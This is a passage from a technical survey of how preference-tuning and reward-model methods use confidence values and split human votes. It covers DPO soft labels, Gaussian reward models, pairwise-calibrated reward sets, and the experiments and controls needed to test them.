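Furuta and colleagues took their soft labels from PaLM 2-L, a Google language model. They showed it a prompt and two outputs, recorded the probability that it would name each one as better, and averaged the results over both orders of the outputs. They left soft labels from human votes to future work.

Most labels for existing datasets were above 0.95, which is close to a hard label. To get closer contests, the researchers paired winning outputs with new ones from PaLM 2-L, and they built another dataset from step-by-step plans for everyday activities. They then tuned a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the tuned model's answers to its own:

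| Dataset | DPO, hard labels | DPO, soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, without the most confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, with more low-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

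Soft-label training uses the same form of loss as VDPO, with a separate label for each pair, but it did worse than hard-label training on five of the six datasets. It fell furthest behind on the plans, where moderate labels were most common and information about each pair should have been most useful.

Soft labels may help most when ordinary DPO overshoots, which could explain why this result differs from the LLaMA one. On the everyday plans, DPO raised the win rate from 47.7% to 83.2%, so there was little damage for soft labels to prevent. Soft-label DPO may also need a smaller $\beta$ than ordinary DPO, as it did in Furuta and colleagues' toy problem.

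Geometric averaging beat hard labels on all six datasets. The experiment also includes something close to a control with constant confidence, because if every pair had the same confidence value, the geometric-averaged loss would be identical to ordinary DPO with a smaller $\beta$. Furuta and colleagues compared values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 on the everyday plans. The best result for geometric averaging, at 0.3, was higher than the best for DPO, at 0.1. This suggests that the differences between labels helped, in addition to their average strength. But 0.1 was the lowest value tested, and DPO might have done better below it.

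PaLM 2-L also supplied both the labels and the verdicts. Soft labels contain more information about PaLM 2-L's preferences than hard labels do, so a generator trained on them has an advantage when PaLM 2-L is the judge. Geometric averaging also did better than DPO against answers from GPT-4, winning 72.4% of the time on the everyday plans compared with 66.2% for DPO, but PaLM 2-L was still the judge. The probability that one model assigns to an answer may also differ from the share of people who would choose it.

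### Few votes in image classification

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested the use of small numbers of human votes in image classification. For each photograph, they drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes from a larger set of human labels. They then compared soft labels with drawing one vote at random in each pass and with cycling through the votes. Lower scores mean a closer match to the full distribution of human labels.

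| Votes per image | Soft label | One random vote per pass | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Both methods did better than soft labels at every number of votes, as did a third version that cycled through the votes in a different order. Separate votes therefore did better in all twelve comparisons, and in nine of them they did better in all five training runs. None of these results is statistically significant after correction for twelve tests. With only five runs, none could have been, because the smallest possible p-value before correction is 0.031.

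The size of the effect is also uncertain. Soft labels scored 0.024 worse with 50 votes than with 25, although more votes should help. That difference is about as large as some of the gains from using separate votes, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.04. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared methods within the same run, which removes some of the variation between runs. Accuracy was similar for all the methods.

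On average, a randomly drawn vote gives the same gradient as a soft label, so the benefit of drawing votes must come from the path training takes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that networks trained on separate votes ended in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the parameters affect the loss less.

This benefit may not carry over to preference tuning. When the researchers drew labels at random from all the votes, the score rose from 0.503 with a new draw every pass to 0.546 with a new draw every 5 passes, 0.605 every 10 and 0.669 every 50. In the last case, each image had only four draws in 200 passes. A generator that makes three passes over its preference data gets at most three draws per example.

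In the comparison that used all the votes, constant smoothing scored 0.626, a little under halfway from 0.73 for majority labels to 0.51 for soft labels. But the uncertainty of networks trained with constant smoothing correlated less with human disagreement about the images (0.21) than that of networks trained with majority labels (0.29) or soft labels (0.39). On this task the differences between labels clearly added information, though each image had many more than three votes.

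Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also ran a shuffled control, in which they moved each set of votes to a different image. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Because a photograph of a cat could have votes mostly for "truck", the control shows that correct answers matter, but it doesn't show whether the confidence values do. In a preference dataset, a shuffle that isolates confidence has to leave the winner of each pair unchanged.

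### Reversed labels for image generators

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tuned two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 959,000 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, gives a label less weight if predictions from the current generator and averaged earlier copies of it contradict the label or keep changing.

The table adds Adaptive-DPO to the label-reversal test described earlier, with ImageReward scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on validation prompts:

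| Labels reversed | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Reversing 30% of the labels lowered Adaptive-DPO's score by 0.12 and Diffusion-DPO's by 0.21. But Adaptive-DPO already had three quarters of its resulting lead with the original labels, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues take as evidence that Pick-a-Pic contains many harmful minority labels.

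The advantage may also be large because the baseline, Diffusion-DPO, was weak. It scored 0.16, while training the generator to imitate the preferred images, without using the rejected ones, scored 0.31. The advantage was much smaller on the larger generator, SDXL, where Diffusion-DPO scored 0.87 and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.95.

The formula for turning suspicion into a weight had a large effect on the score. Four formulas, all using the same estimate of how suspicious each label was, scored 0.43, 0.37, 0.21 and 0.07, and the last is worse than using no weights. A developer who tests one formula and sees no improvement therefore can't conclude that the confidence values are useless. Removing the method's other component, a target margin that varies between pairs, lowered the score only from 0.43 to 0.41.

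Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried replacing each label with the majority vote of the original human judge and four scoring models. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO then scored 0.32, so better hard labels alone accounted for 0.16 of the 0.27 points gained. The researchers also used the same four models to evaluate the generators, which gave this version an unusual advantage. Even so, the result shows that extra judgments can help without any confidence value, by changing which image counts as the winner.

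### Confidence inferred during training

Other methods combine a model's predictions with information about raters. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability $w$ that each recorded choice is correct:

$$w = \frac{p_\theta\,\eta}{p_\theta\,\eta + (1-p_\theta)(1-\eta)}.$$

Here $p_\theta = \sigma(m)$ is the generator's current probability for the recorded choice, $m$ is the margin, and $\eta$ is the estimated reliability of the rater who made the choice. The method uses $w$ as a soft label and updates each rater's reliability toward the average $w$ of that rater's votes. Like Dawid and Skene's model, it treats each vote as either right or wrong about a single true winner.

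At the start of training, $p_\theta$ is 0.5 and $w$ equals $\eta$. With a reliability $\eta$ of 0.9, this is the same as constant smoothing at 0.1. If the generator later gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.05, $w$ falls to 0.32. The push toward the recorded choice, $w - p_\theta$, is then 0.27, compared with 0.95 for ordinary DPO.

Whenever the reliability is above one half, $w$ is larger than $p_\theta$, so the loss still pushes the generator toward the recorded choice, although Cao and colleagues write that the loss reverses direction on labels that are probably wrong. The method reduces the influence of a contradicted label, but the generator has to learn the opposite preference from other pairs.

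In their main experiments, the researchers used datasets without rater identities, so they treated all the labels as coming from one rater. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to a set of instructions, the method (called LCPO in an earlier version of the paper) raised the length-corrected win rate of Mistral 7B from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. Seven other combinations of the initial reliability and its updating speed gave Mistral win rates of 30.1% to 33.4%, still better than DPO but well below 35.5%. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmark, so the seven-point gain is probably an overestimate.

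They also report clear gains over DPO on MultiPref, which records who cast each vote and so is closer to a real panel than the other language experiments. The gains could come from smoothing the labels, from giving less weight to choices to which the generator assigns low probability, or from distinguishing reliable raters from unreliable ones. Setting every rater's reliability to the same value would remove only the last of these and show how much the raters' records contribute.

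*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses only the generator's margins. It compares each pair's margin with a running average and assigns the pair partly to each of three states: the label is correct, the label is reversed, or the pair is close to a tie. Training then increases the margin, decreases it or moves it toward zero, in proportion to these assignments. The method starts with ordinary DPO and applies strong corrections only when one state clearly dominates.

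A margin below the average counts as evidence that the label is reversed, so some pairs would look suspicious even if every label were correct. The starting assumptions about the three states and the confidence requirement limit the resulting errors, but they provide no way to tell a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn.

Cho, Ahn and Yun trained three models on UltraFeedback Binarized and measured how often each method beat DPO on seven sets of prompts. Their results also test constant smoothing and RE-PO. The table gives simple averages over the seven sets, and 50% means no difference from DPO:

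| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant smoothing | 46.3% | 46.4% | 45.5% |
| RE-PO | 53.4% | 51.3% | 44.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2% | 59.4% | 63.3% |

Constant smoothing did worse than DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons. DPO had greatly improved all three models, so this result fits the Pythia and PaLM experiments, where smoothing helped little when ordinary DPO was working well. RE-PO did better than DPO in 11 of the 21 comparisons, a much weaker result than its own paper reported, although the comparisons were run by another group, which may not have found the best settings for it.

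Across a wider set of 57 comparisons, PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5%, against 55.5% for the next-best method. The size of the advantage depends partly on the judge. For Qwen2.5 7B, PLC-DPO's win rate on the Vicuna prompts was 76.9% in the main results but 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. On AlpacaEval 2, it fell from 61.4% to 56.8% with the same change of judge, almost the same as the 56.5% for ROPO, a method that filters out suspicious pairs.

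Semi-supervised methods use a model to label pairs that no person has judged. *DeDPO* does this for image generators by combining a small set of human preferences with a larger set of labels from an AI model. It corrects for the difference between the AI labels and the human ones, because averaging the loss over both sets would also teach the generator the AI model's mistakes. Cho, Ahn and Yun describe related methods that estimate how trustworthy each label is, then give uncertain labels less weight or soften them.

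Methods that infer confidence need only one label per pair, so a developer with three votes per pair could use them instead of vote-based confidence. But the chance-level results for reward-model margins on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest that inferred and vote-based confidence measure different things. A gain from inferred confidence therefore doesn't show that confidence from three votes would give the same gain.

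### The missing test

None of the preference experiments above attaches confidence values from three raters to pairs and compares them with both controls, shuffled values and constant smoothing of equal average strength. A developer could run this test on any dataset with three independent votes per pair. If votes were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, as in the research-report dataset, the fitted values of 0.85 and 0.62 would average 0.75. Four copies of the same generator would then train on the same pairs with the same majority winners but different labels:

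| Version | Label for the winner of a 3-0 vote | Label for the winner of a 2-1 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1 | 1 |
| Constant smoothing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Real confidence | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled confidence | 0.85 or 0.62 at random | 0.85 or 0.62 at random |

The developer makes the shuffled version by permuting the confidence values across pairs and leaving the winners in place. It has the same number of 0.85 and 0.62 labels as the real version, but they no longer depend on the votes. If the generator did better with real values than with shuffled ones, the advantage would have to come from the link between the confidence values and the split votes.

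With soft-label DPO, the shuffled version should behave much like constant smoothing, because the random labels average 0.75 on any group of similar pairs and so mainly add noise to the constant label. With geometric averaging, the two controls can differ more because the loss isn't linear in the confidence value. For that method, the constant control is ordinary DPO with a smaller $\beta$.

The vote statistics give a rough idea of how much real confidence values could help. Under the Beta distribution fitted to the research reports, the majority label is for the less popular output on 4% of pairs with unanimous votes and 30% of pairs with split votes. With constant smoothing, every pair starts with the same push, and about 15% of the total push is towards the less popular output. With real confidence values and the same total push, split pairs start with a third of the push that unanimous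 pairs get, and that share falls to about 9%. This is a useful improvement in the training signal, but it could easily change the win rate by only one or two points.

Detecting that would take a fairly large experiment. Suppose the generator trained on real confidence values wins 52% of direct comparisons against the one trained on shuffled values. An 80% chance of detecting this requires about 4,900 prompts, six times as many as AlpacaFarm has, assuming one verdict per prompt and no ties. The developer also has to train each version several times, because win rates can vary between runs. If their standard deviation is two points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, before any error from the choice of prompts. The eight-point change in the Pythia experiment suggests the variation could be larger.

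The developer should tune $\beta$ and the learning rate separately for each version, using the same number of trials and prompts that don't appear in the final test. Otherwise, a setting that suits hard labels could make every soft-label version look worse than it is. New human raters from the same pool should compare at least a sample of the final outputs, because a language-model judge may reward length or favor the same answers as the model that made the training labels. The developer should also report results separately for contested and clear pairs, since soft labels could improve answers to contested prompts while weakening preferences on clear ones.

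Even if real confidence values beat both controls, three votes per pair might be a poor use of the budget. The developer could add a fifth version that uses the same number of votes to label three times as many pairs, one vote each. For the research reports, two raters agree about 72% of the time, so a constant label of 0.72 would suit the single votes.

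## Training reward models on split votes

All the methods so far change the label or the loss but keep a model that gives each output a single score. Such a model can represent disagreement only through a small margin. Suppose people privately score explanations of inflation from 1 to 10. They give two nearly identical ice-cream explanations a 6 each and pick one at random. When they compare an explanation in rhyme with one in plain prose, half of them give the rhyme a 9 and the prose a 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both pairs split the raters evenly, so the best-fitting margin is zero for both. But a generator that produces the rhyme disappoints half its readers, while one that produces either ice-cream explanation disappoints nobody.

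A reward model could tell these cases apart if it also learned how much people's scores of an output vary. It could then flag divisive outputs that nobody has voted on. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is cheaper than collecting several votes on every pair.

### Majority labels compared with all votes

Keeping every vote doesn't solve the problem if the model still gives one score per output. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either one majority label per pair or every vote as a separate example. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the higher-scored answer an average probability of 0.79 on agreed pairs and 0.66 on ties. Training on every vote lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.58. Measured by score margin, the extra votes reduced the model's confidence by about half on both kinds of pair.

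They also trained models to predict each answer's helpfulness score from 1 to 5. With combined HelpSteer2 scores as the target, the predicted scores of the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs. The average was 1.34 on diverging pairs where each answer had a rater who found it significantly better, so the model treated firm disagreement more like agreement than like indifference. Reinforcement learning on such scores would push a generator toward one side of a firm dispute almost as hard as toward an answer that everyone prefers.

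### Giving each output a mean and a variance

A Gaussian reward model predicts how people's scores of an output are distributed. It works in four steps:

1. For prompt $x$ and output $y$, the network produces a mean $r(x,y)$ and a standard deviation $s(x,y)$.
2. The model treats the score that a random rater would give the output as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
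3. If the scores of the two outputs are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean $r_1 - r_2$ and variance $s_1^2 + s_2^2$.
4. The rater prefers $y_1$ when the difference is positive, so

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

Suppose the ice-cream answer A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the exact answer B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.36+0.64} = 1$, so $p = \Phi(0.5) = 0.69$. Two outputs with equal means always give $p = 0.5$, whether their standard deviations are small, as for the near-identical explanations, or large, as for the rhyme and the prose.

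Zhang and colleagues also use the strength of each vote. Their model counts a difference below 0.5 in either direction as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. For the inflation pair, it predicts these answers:

| A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 34% | 34% | 14% | 2% |

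Training matches these percentages to the raters' actual answers. It also allows for a rater tending to give similar outputs similar scores. The researchers flag a pair as probably contested when the distance between the two means, minus a multiple of the summed standard deviations, is low.

As in the earlier test of margins, they measure success by how often a firmly contested pair ranks as more contested than an uncontested one. This frequency is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

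| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Gaussian, direction of votes only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Gaussian, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier over the five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

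(Accuracy is how often the model's favourite matches an individual rater's choice.)

The paper's main reported gain of 0.16 matches the rises from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref and from 0.489 to 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 result comes from a model that predicts how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and classes the answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are probable. The best single-score model on MultiPref was much larger and scored 0.494, so the gain over it is 0.12.

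The gain is probably real. If firm disagreements are as common in the 500 test pairs as in the full datasets, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. But an AUROC of 0.615 is still a weak signal. If a developer flags the 10% of MultiPref pairs that look most divisive, about 20% of the flagged pairs will be firmly contested, compared with about 11% of all MultiPref pairs. This estimate assumes that the scores of contested and uncontested pairs follow normal curves of equal width.

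### Why pairwise votes can't fix the variance

The Gaussian model's predictions depend only on the ratio between the difference in means and the combined standard deviation. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged:

| Version | A: mean, standard deviation | B: mean, standard deviation | Difference in means | Combined standard deviation | $p$ |
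|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Doubled | 2, 1.2 | 1, 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Times ten | 10, 6 | 5, 8 | 5 | 10 | 0.69 |

Votes for A or B can't show which row is right, no matter how many are collected. Fang and colleagues prove this for the whole model and call it non-identifiability, meaning that different parameter values predict exactly the same data. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by fixing the amount of noise in advance. Raters also never compare answers to different prompts, so the multiplier could differ between prompts. Votes alone therefore can't show that one prompt draws more extreme reactions than another.

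Split votes can show something about relative variances if raters compare at least three outputs for the same prompt. Suppose outputs A and B have means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.2, while a divisive output C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A then beats C 69% of the time, C beats B 69% of the time, and A beats B almost always. A Bradley-Terry model that fits the two 69% results predicts that A beats B only 83% of the time. But MultiPref averages fewer than two pairs per prompt, so it has few such triples.

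Vote strength helps more, because the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale. Doubling the means and standard deviations for the inflation pair leaves $p$ at 0.69 but lowers the predicted share of ties from 34% to 17%, and raters' answers can show which prediction is closer. This may partly explain why the Gaussian model that ignored ties and strength did worse in the AUROC test. However, its accuracy was also far below every other model's, so it may have trained badly.

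### Two quality thresholds as anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding labels for single outputs. Each output gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its score reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Together they amount to a grade of poor, middling or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of people who place the output above each threshold, then

$$q_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r-\tau_k}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1,$$

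where $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. The two shares give two equations, which is enough to solve for the two unknowns.

Let the thresholds be −1 and 1. If 98% of people place an output above the low threshold and 2% place it above the high one, nearly everyone finds it middling, and the formulas give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2, because 31% of people find the output good and 31% find it poor.

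The training loss adds 0.1 times the loss on these grades to a soft-label loss based on vote shares. Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each output and discard pairs with a vote share of exactly one half. This removes every 2-2 vote from MultiPref, so training excludes the most evenly divided pairs.

Preference datasets rarely contain grades for individual answers, so the researchers generated them with other models. One version uses scores from a Skywork reward model. Two others use DeepSeek language models, which rated each answer on six qualities, including accuracy and clarity. The researchers labeled answers in the lowest quarter of scores as poor and those in the highest quarter as good.

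The proof assumes that labels vary from person to person, so that $q_1$ and $q_2$ are shares of people. These grades don't meet that assumption, because a grading model gives each output one fixed grade. A network that learned to predict these grades perfectly would put every $q_k$ near 0 or 1 and every standard deviation near zero, however much people disagreed. The learned variance may therefore partly measure how hard the grading model's grades are to predict. In a simulation, the method recovered the true means and variances, but the grades came from the same simulated scores as the votes.

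The table compares accuracy on two benchmarks. RewardBench contains pairs with a known better answer, and PPE-P contains human preferences. The last column gives the range over the three sources of grades.

| Training votes and model size | Benchmark | Majority labels | Vote shares | Gaussian | Gaussian with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 8B | RewardBench | 69.0% | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
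| MultiPref, 8B | PPE-P | 59.9% | 60.4% | 60.9% | 60.5–61.3% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | RewardBench | 85.1% | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | PPE-P | 60.0% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.3–61.8% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | RewardBench | 77.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 79.9–83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | PPE-P | 60.3% | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4–63.0% |

The anchors helped most on RewardBench with models trained on MultiPref and HelpSteer3. With models trained on HelpSteer2, they made little difference on RewardBench but added about a point on PPE-P. For a 1B model trained on HelpSteer2, RewardBench accuracy was 68.7% with the plain Gaussian model and between 72.7% and 74.9% with anchors, but training on majority labels alone gave 73.5%.

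Part of the gain probably comes from the grading models' own knowledge of quality. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above any model in the table. None of the competing models received the grades, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of a well-measured variance from the benefit of extra labels. Giving the same grades to a model with a single score per output would separate them. Copying the graders can't explain the whole gain, because one DeepSeek grader scored 81.7% on RewardBench, while models trained with its grades reached 83.1% on MultiPref and 83.8% on HelpSteer3.

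A developer could also get the grades from people. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer separately, so the shares of raters who scored an answer above each of two chosen values could serve as the anchors. The grades would be noisy for any one answer but would reflect human disagreement.

The two Bradley-Terry columns differ only in whether the label records the split, so comparing them directly tests the value of a few votes. Vote shares did better than majority labels in all six rows, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. But with smaller models trained on MultiPref, majority labels did better on RewardBench, by 75.9% to 71.7% with a 3B model and by 58.6% to 44.7% with a 1B model. The experiment has no control that smooths every label by the same amount, so even the favourable results don't show that it matters which pairs had split votes.

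Vote shares also had mixed effects on the predicted probabilities. On PPE-P, the average log loss of the 8B model trained on MultiPref was 0.91 with majority labels and 0.66 with vote shares. The majority-label model was so overconfident that it did worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.69. On HelpSteer2, however, the loss was 0.67 with majority labels and 0.73 with vote shares.

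### Uncertain scores for images

*HPSv3* applies a similar idea to images. Its reward model reads an image and its prompt, and produces a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for the image's score. To get a preference probability, it averages the Bradley-Terry formula over all the scores that the two images might have:

$$p = \iint \sigma_{\text{log}}(r_1 - r_2)\; \mathcal{N}(r_1 \mid \mu_1,\sigma_1)\; \mathcal{N}(r_2 \mid \mu_2,\sigma_2)\; dr_1\, dr_2.$$

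Here $\sigma_{\text{log}}$ is the logistic function and $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal density. The loss is $-\log p$ for the image that raters preferred. A large spread pulls $p$ toward one half, which lowers the loss when the model ranks a hard pair wrongly but raises it when the model ranks the pair correctly.

The logistic function adds a fixed amount of noise, so multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number now changes the predictions. But votes on one pair still can't determine the spread. A difference of 1 between the means with no spread gives $p = 0.73$, and so does a difference of 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.95 for each image.

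The researchers tested the loss by training the same model with an ordinary ranking loss, which uses a single score:

| Test set | Single score | Score with uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% | 0.7 |
| PickScore | 70.6% | 72.8% | 2.2 |
| HPDv2 | 85.3% | 85.4% | 0.1 |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% | 0.6 |

The gains all go in the same direction, but most are small, and *HPSv3* doesn't report how much results vary between training runs. The underlying model's size mattered far more. On HPDv3, keeping the same loss but replacing a 2B model with the 7B one raised accuracy by 10.6 points.

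This ablation also provides little evidence about split votes. The 95% confidence filter described earlier had already removed most of the disagreement from the rater panels' pairs. Other pairs came from Midjourney users, each of whom picked a favourite among images made for their own prompt. In both cases, the loss uses only the winner. The model can still learn that some kinds of image win unpredictably, but the experiment measures only accuracy and doesn't check whether a large spread corresponds to images people disagree about.

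### A set of reward models that matches the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models, each with its own consistent ranking of outputs. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of outputs, the total weight of the models that rank one output above the other equals the share of people who prefer that output.

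Suppose raters compare three explanations of inflation: A uses ice cream, B is exact and C tells a story. Two thirds of the pool prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. Three equally weighted reward models can reproduce these shares:

| Comparison | Share of the pool | Model 1 (A, C, B) | Model 2 (A, B, C) | Model 3 (B, C, A) | Share of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
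| A over B | 67% | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| A over C | 67% | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| B over C | 67% | No | Yes | Yes | 67% |

(The brackets give each model's ranking, best first.)

Model 2 alone would agree with the majority on every pair, but it would represent each 67% as 100%, a squared error of 0.11 per pair.

Matching the vote shares doesn't reveal what the raters want. If votes on every pair split evenly, half the pool might rank the outputs A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Alternatively, half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first case and A is nobody's favourite in the second, but the votes on pairs are the same. The paper therefore aims for any set that fits the votes and doesn't try to recover the real groups. Finding out how many people like each output best would require raters to rank or choose among more than two outputs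 at once.

The set of models can be small. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on a pair would be $p(1-p)/k$, the same as the variance of a vote share. The average $p(1-p)$ for the research reports is an estimated 0.14, so copying 14 people would reduce the error to 0.01. In practice, developers have only votes, so the paper builds the set one model at a time. It trains the first model on vote shares and each later one on the remaining gap, then readjusts all the weights.

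The researchers trained eight reward models in this way on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Sets of only two to four models often matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model that ranks outputs without predicting probabilities. The gains tapered off at around six models. The researchers didn't compare the sets with a single Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, which also predicts probabilities and might match the votes just as well. The models in each set ranked new answers differently, but weak models can differ because of noise as well as because they learned different preferences.

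Panels of three are too small for this test. Even a perfectly calibrated set has an expected error of $p(1-p)/3$ against three votes, because the votes vary. The paper's best score for a single model assumes that the model always picks the observed majority. With three votes and no ties, its error is 0 after a unanimous vote and $1/9$ after a split vote. Split votes occur with probability $3p(1-p)$, so its average error is also $p(1-p)/3$. A perfectly calibrated set could therefore only equal this score on average, though it could do better with four votes and no ties.

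### What reaches the generator

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes one number per output. If that number is the mean, training ignores the variance, so an output that everyone finds fairly good can get the same reward as one that half the pool loves and half dislikes.

Even the pool's division on a single pair largely disappears from the generator's output. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts that two thirds of the pool prefer A to B, a margin of 0.69. The generator that best trades score against drift multiplies its original odds of A over B by $e^{0.69/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this doubles the odds, so a generator that gave both answers equally often now gives A twice as often as B. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A about a thousand times as often, and the third of the pool that prefers B would almost never see it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls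 this strengthening of the majority view "preference collapse".

Two reward models that fit the data equally well could produce very different generators, because the votes don't determine the scale of the Gaussian model. In the example with means of 1.0 and 0.5, the best generator at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of A by about 150. If we double all the means and standard deviations, the model predicts the same votes, but the factor rises to about 22,000.

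A developer can make the generator account for the variance by rewarding a low quantile of the score. Fang and colleagues use $r + \Phi^{-1}(q)\,s$, where $r$ is the mean and $s$ is the standard deviation. For $q = 0.1$, this is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. An output with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 then gets a reward of −0.9, while a less divisive one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.4.

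They tested this by having reward models trained on MultiPref choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts. A separate reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the chosen answers higher on average when the selection used lower quantiles. In reinforcement learning, UltraRM-13b's scores soon fell when the generator trained on the majority-label model or the plain Gaussian model, but stayed high with the anchored models. UltraRM-13b gives each answer a single score, so these results can't show whether people with minority tastes were better served.

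A high variance may also come from a reward model's own uncertainty due to limited training data. *RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes this uncertainty from the variation between raters, which mean-and-variance models are meant to capture. Researchers commonly estimate the model's uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. If the generator starts producing unfamiliar text, penalizing this uncertainty can stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model. Penalizing human disagreement, however, favours bland answers that few people dislike. A developer who wants only to prevent exploitation could penalize differences between the models' scores without penalizing disagreement between raters.

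A developer can preserve minority tastes by tuning a separate generator on each reward model in a pairwise-calibrated set. The developer can then show users several answers, let them choose a generator, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight. Averaging the rewards and tuning one generator on the result would lose the minority tastes again.

The usual tests may not show what the generator has lost. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of answers from MultiPref, it named a winner on 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. They then used their five-score classifier to find the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that also uses a language model as judge. Of the top 50, 21 led some models to comply and others to refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Another eight were underspecified. A model asked for clarification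 on six of these and lost on five. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, because otherwise a generator loses points for handling divisive prompts with care.
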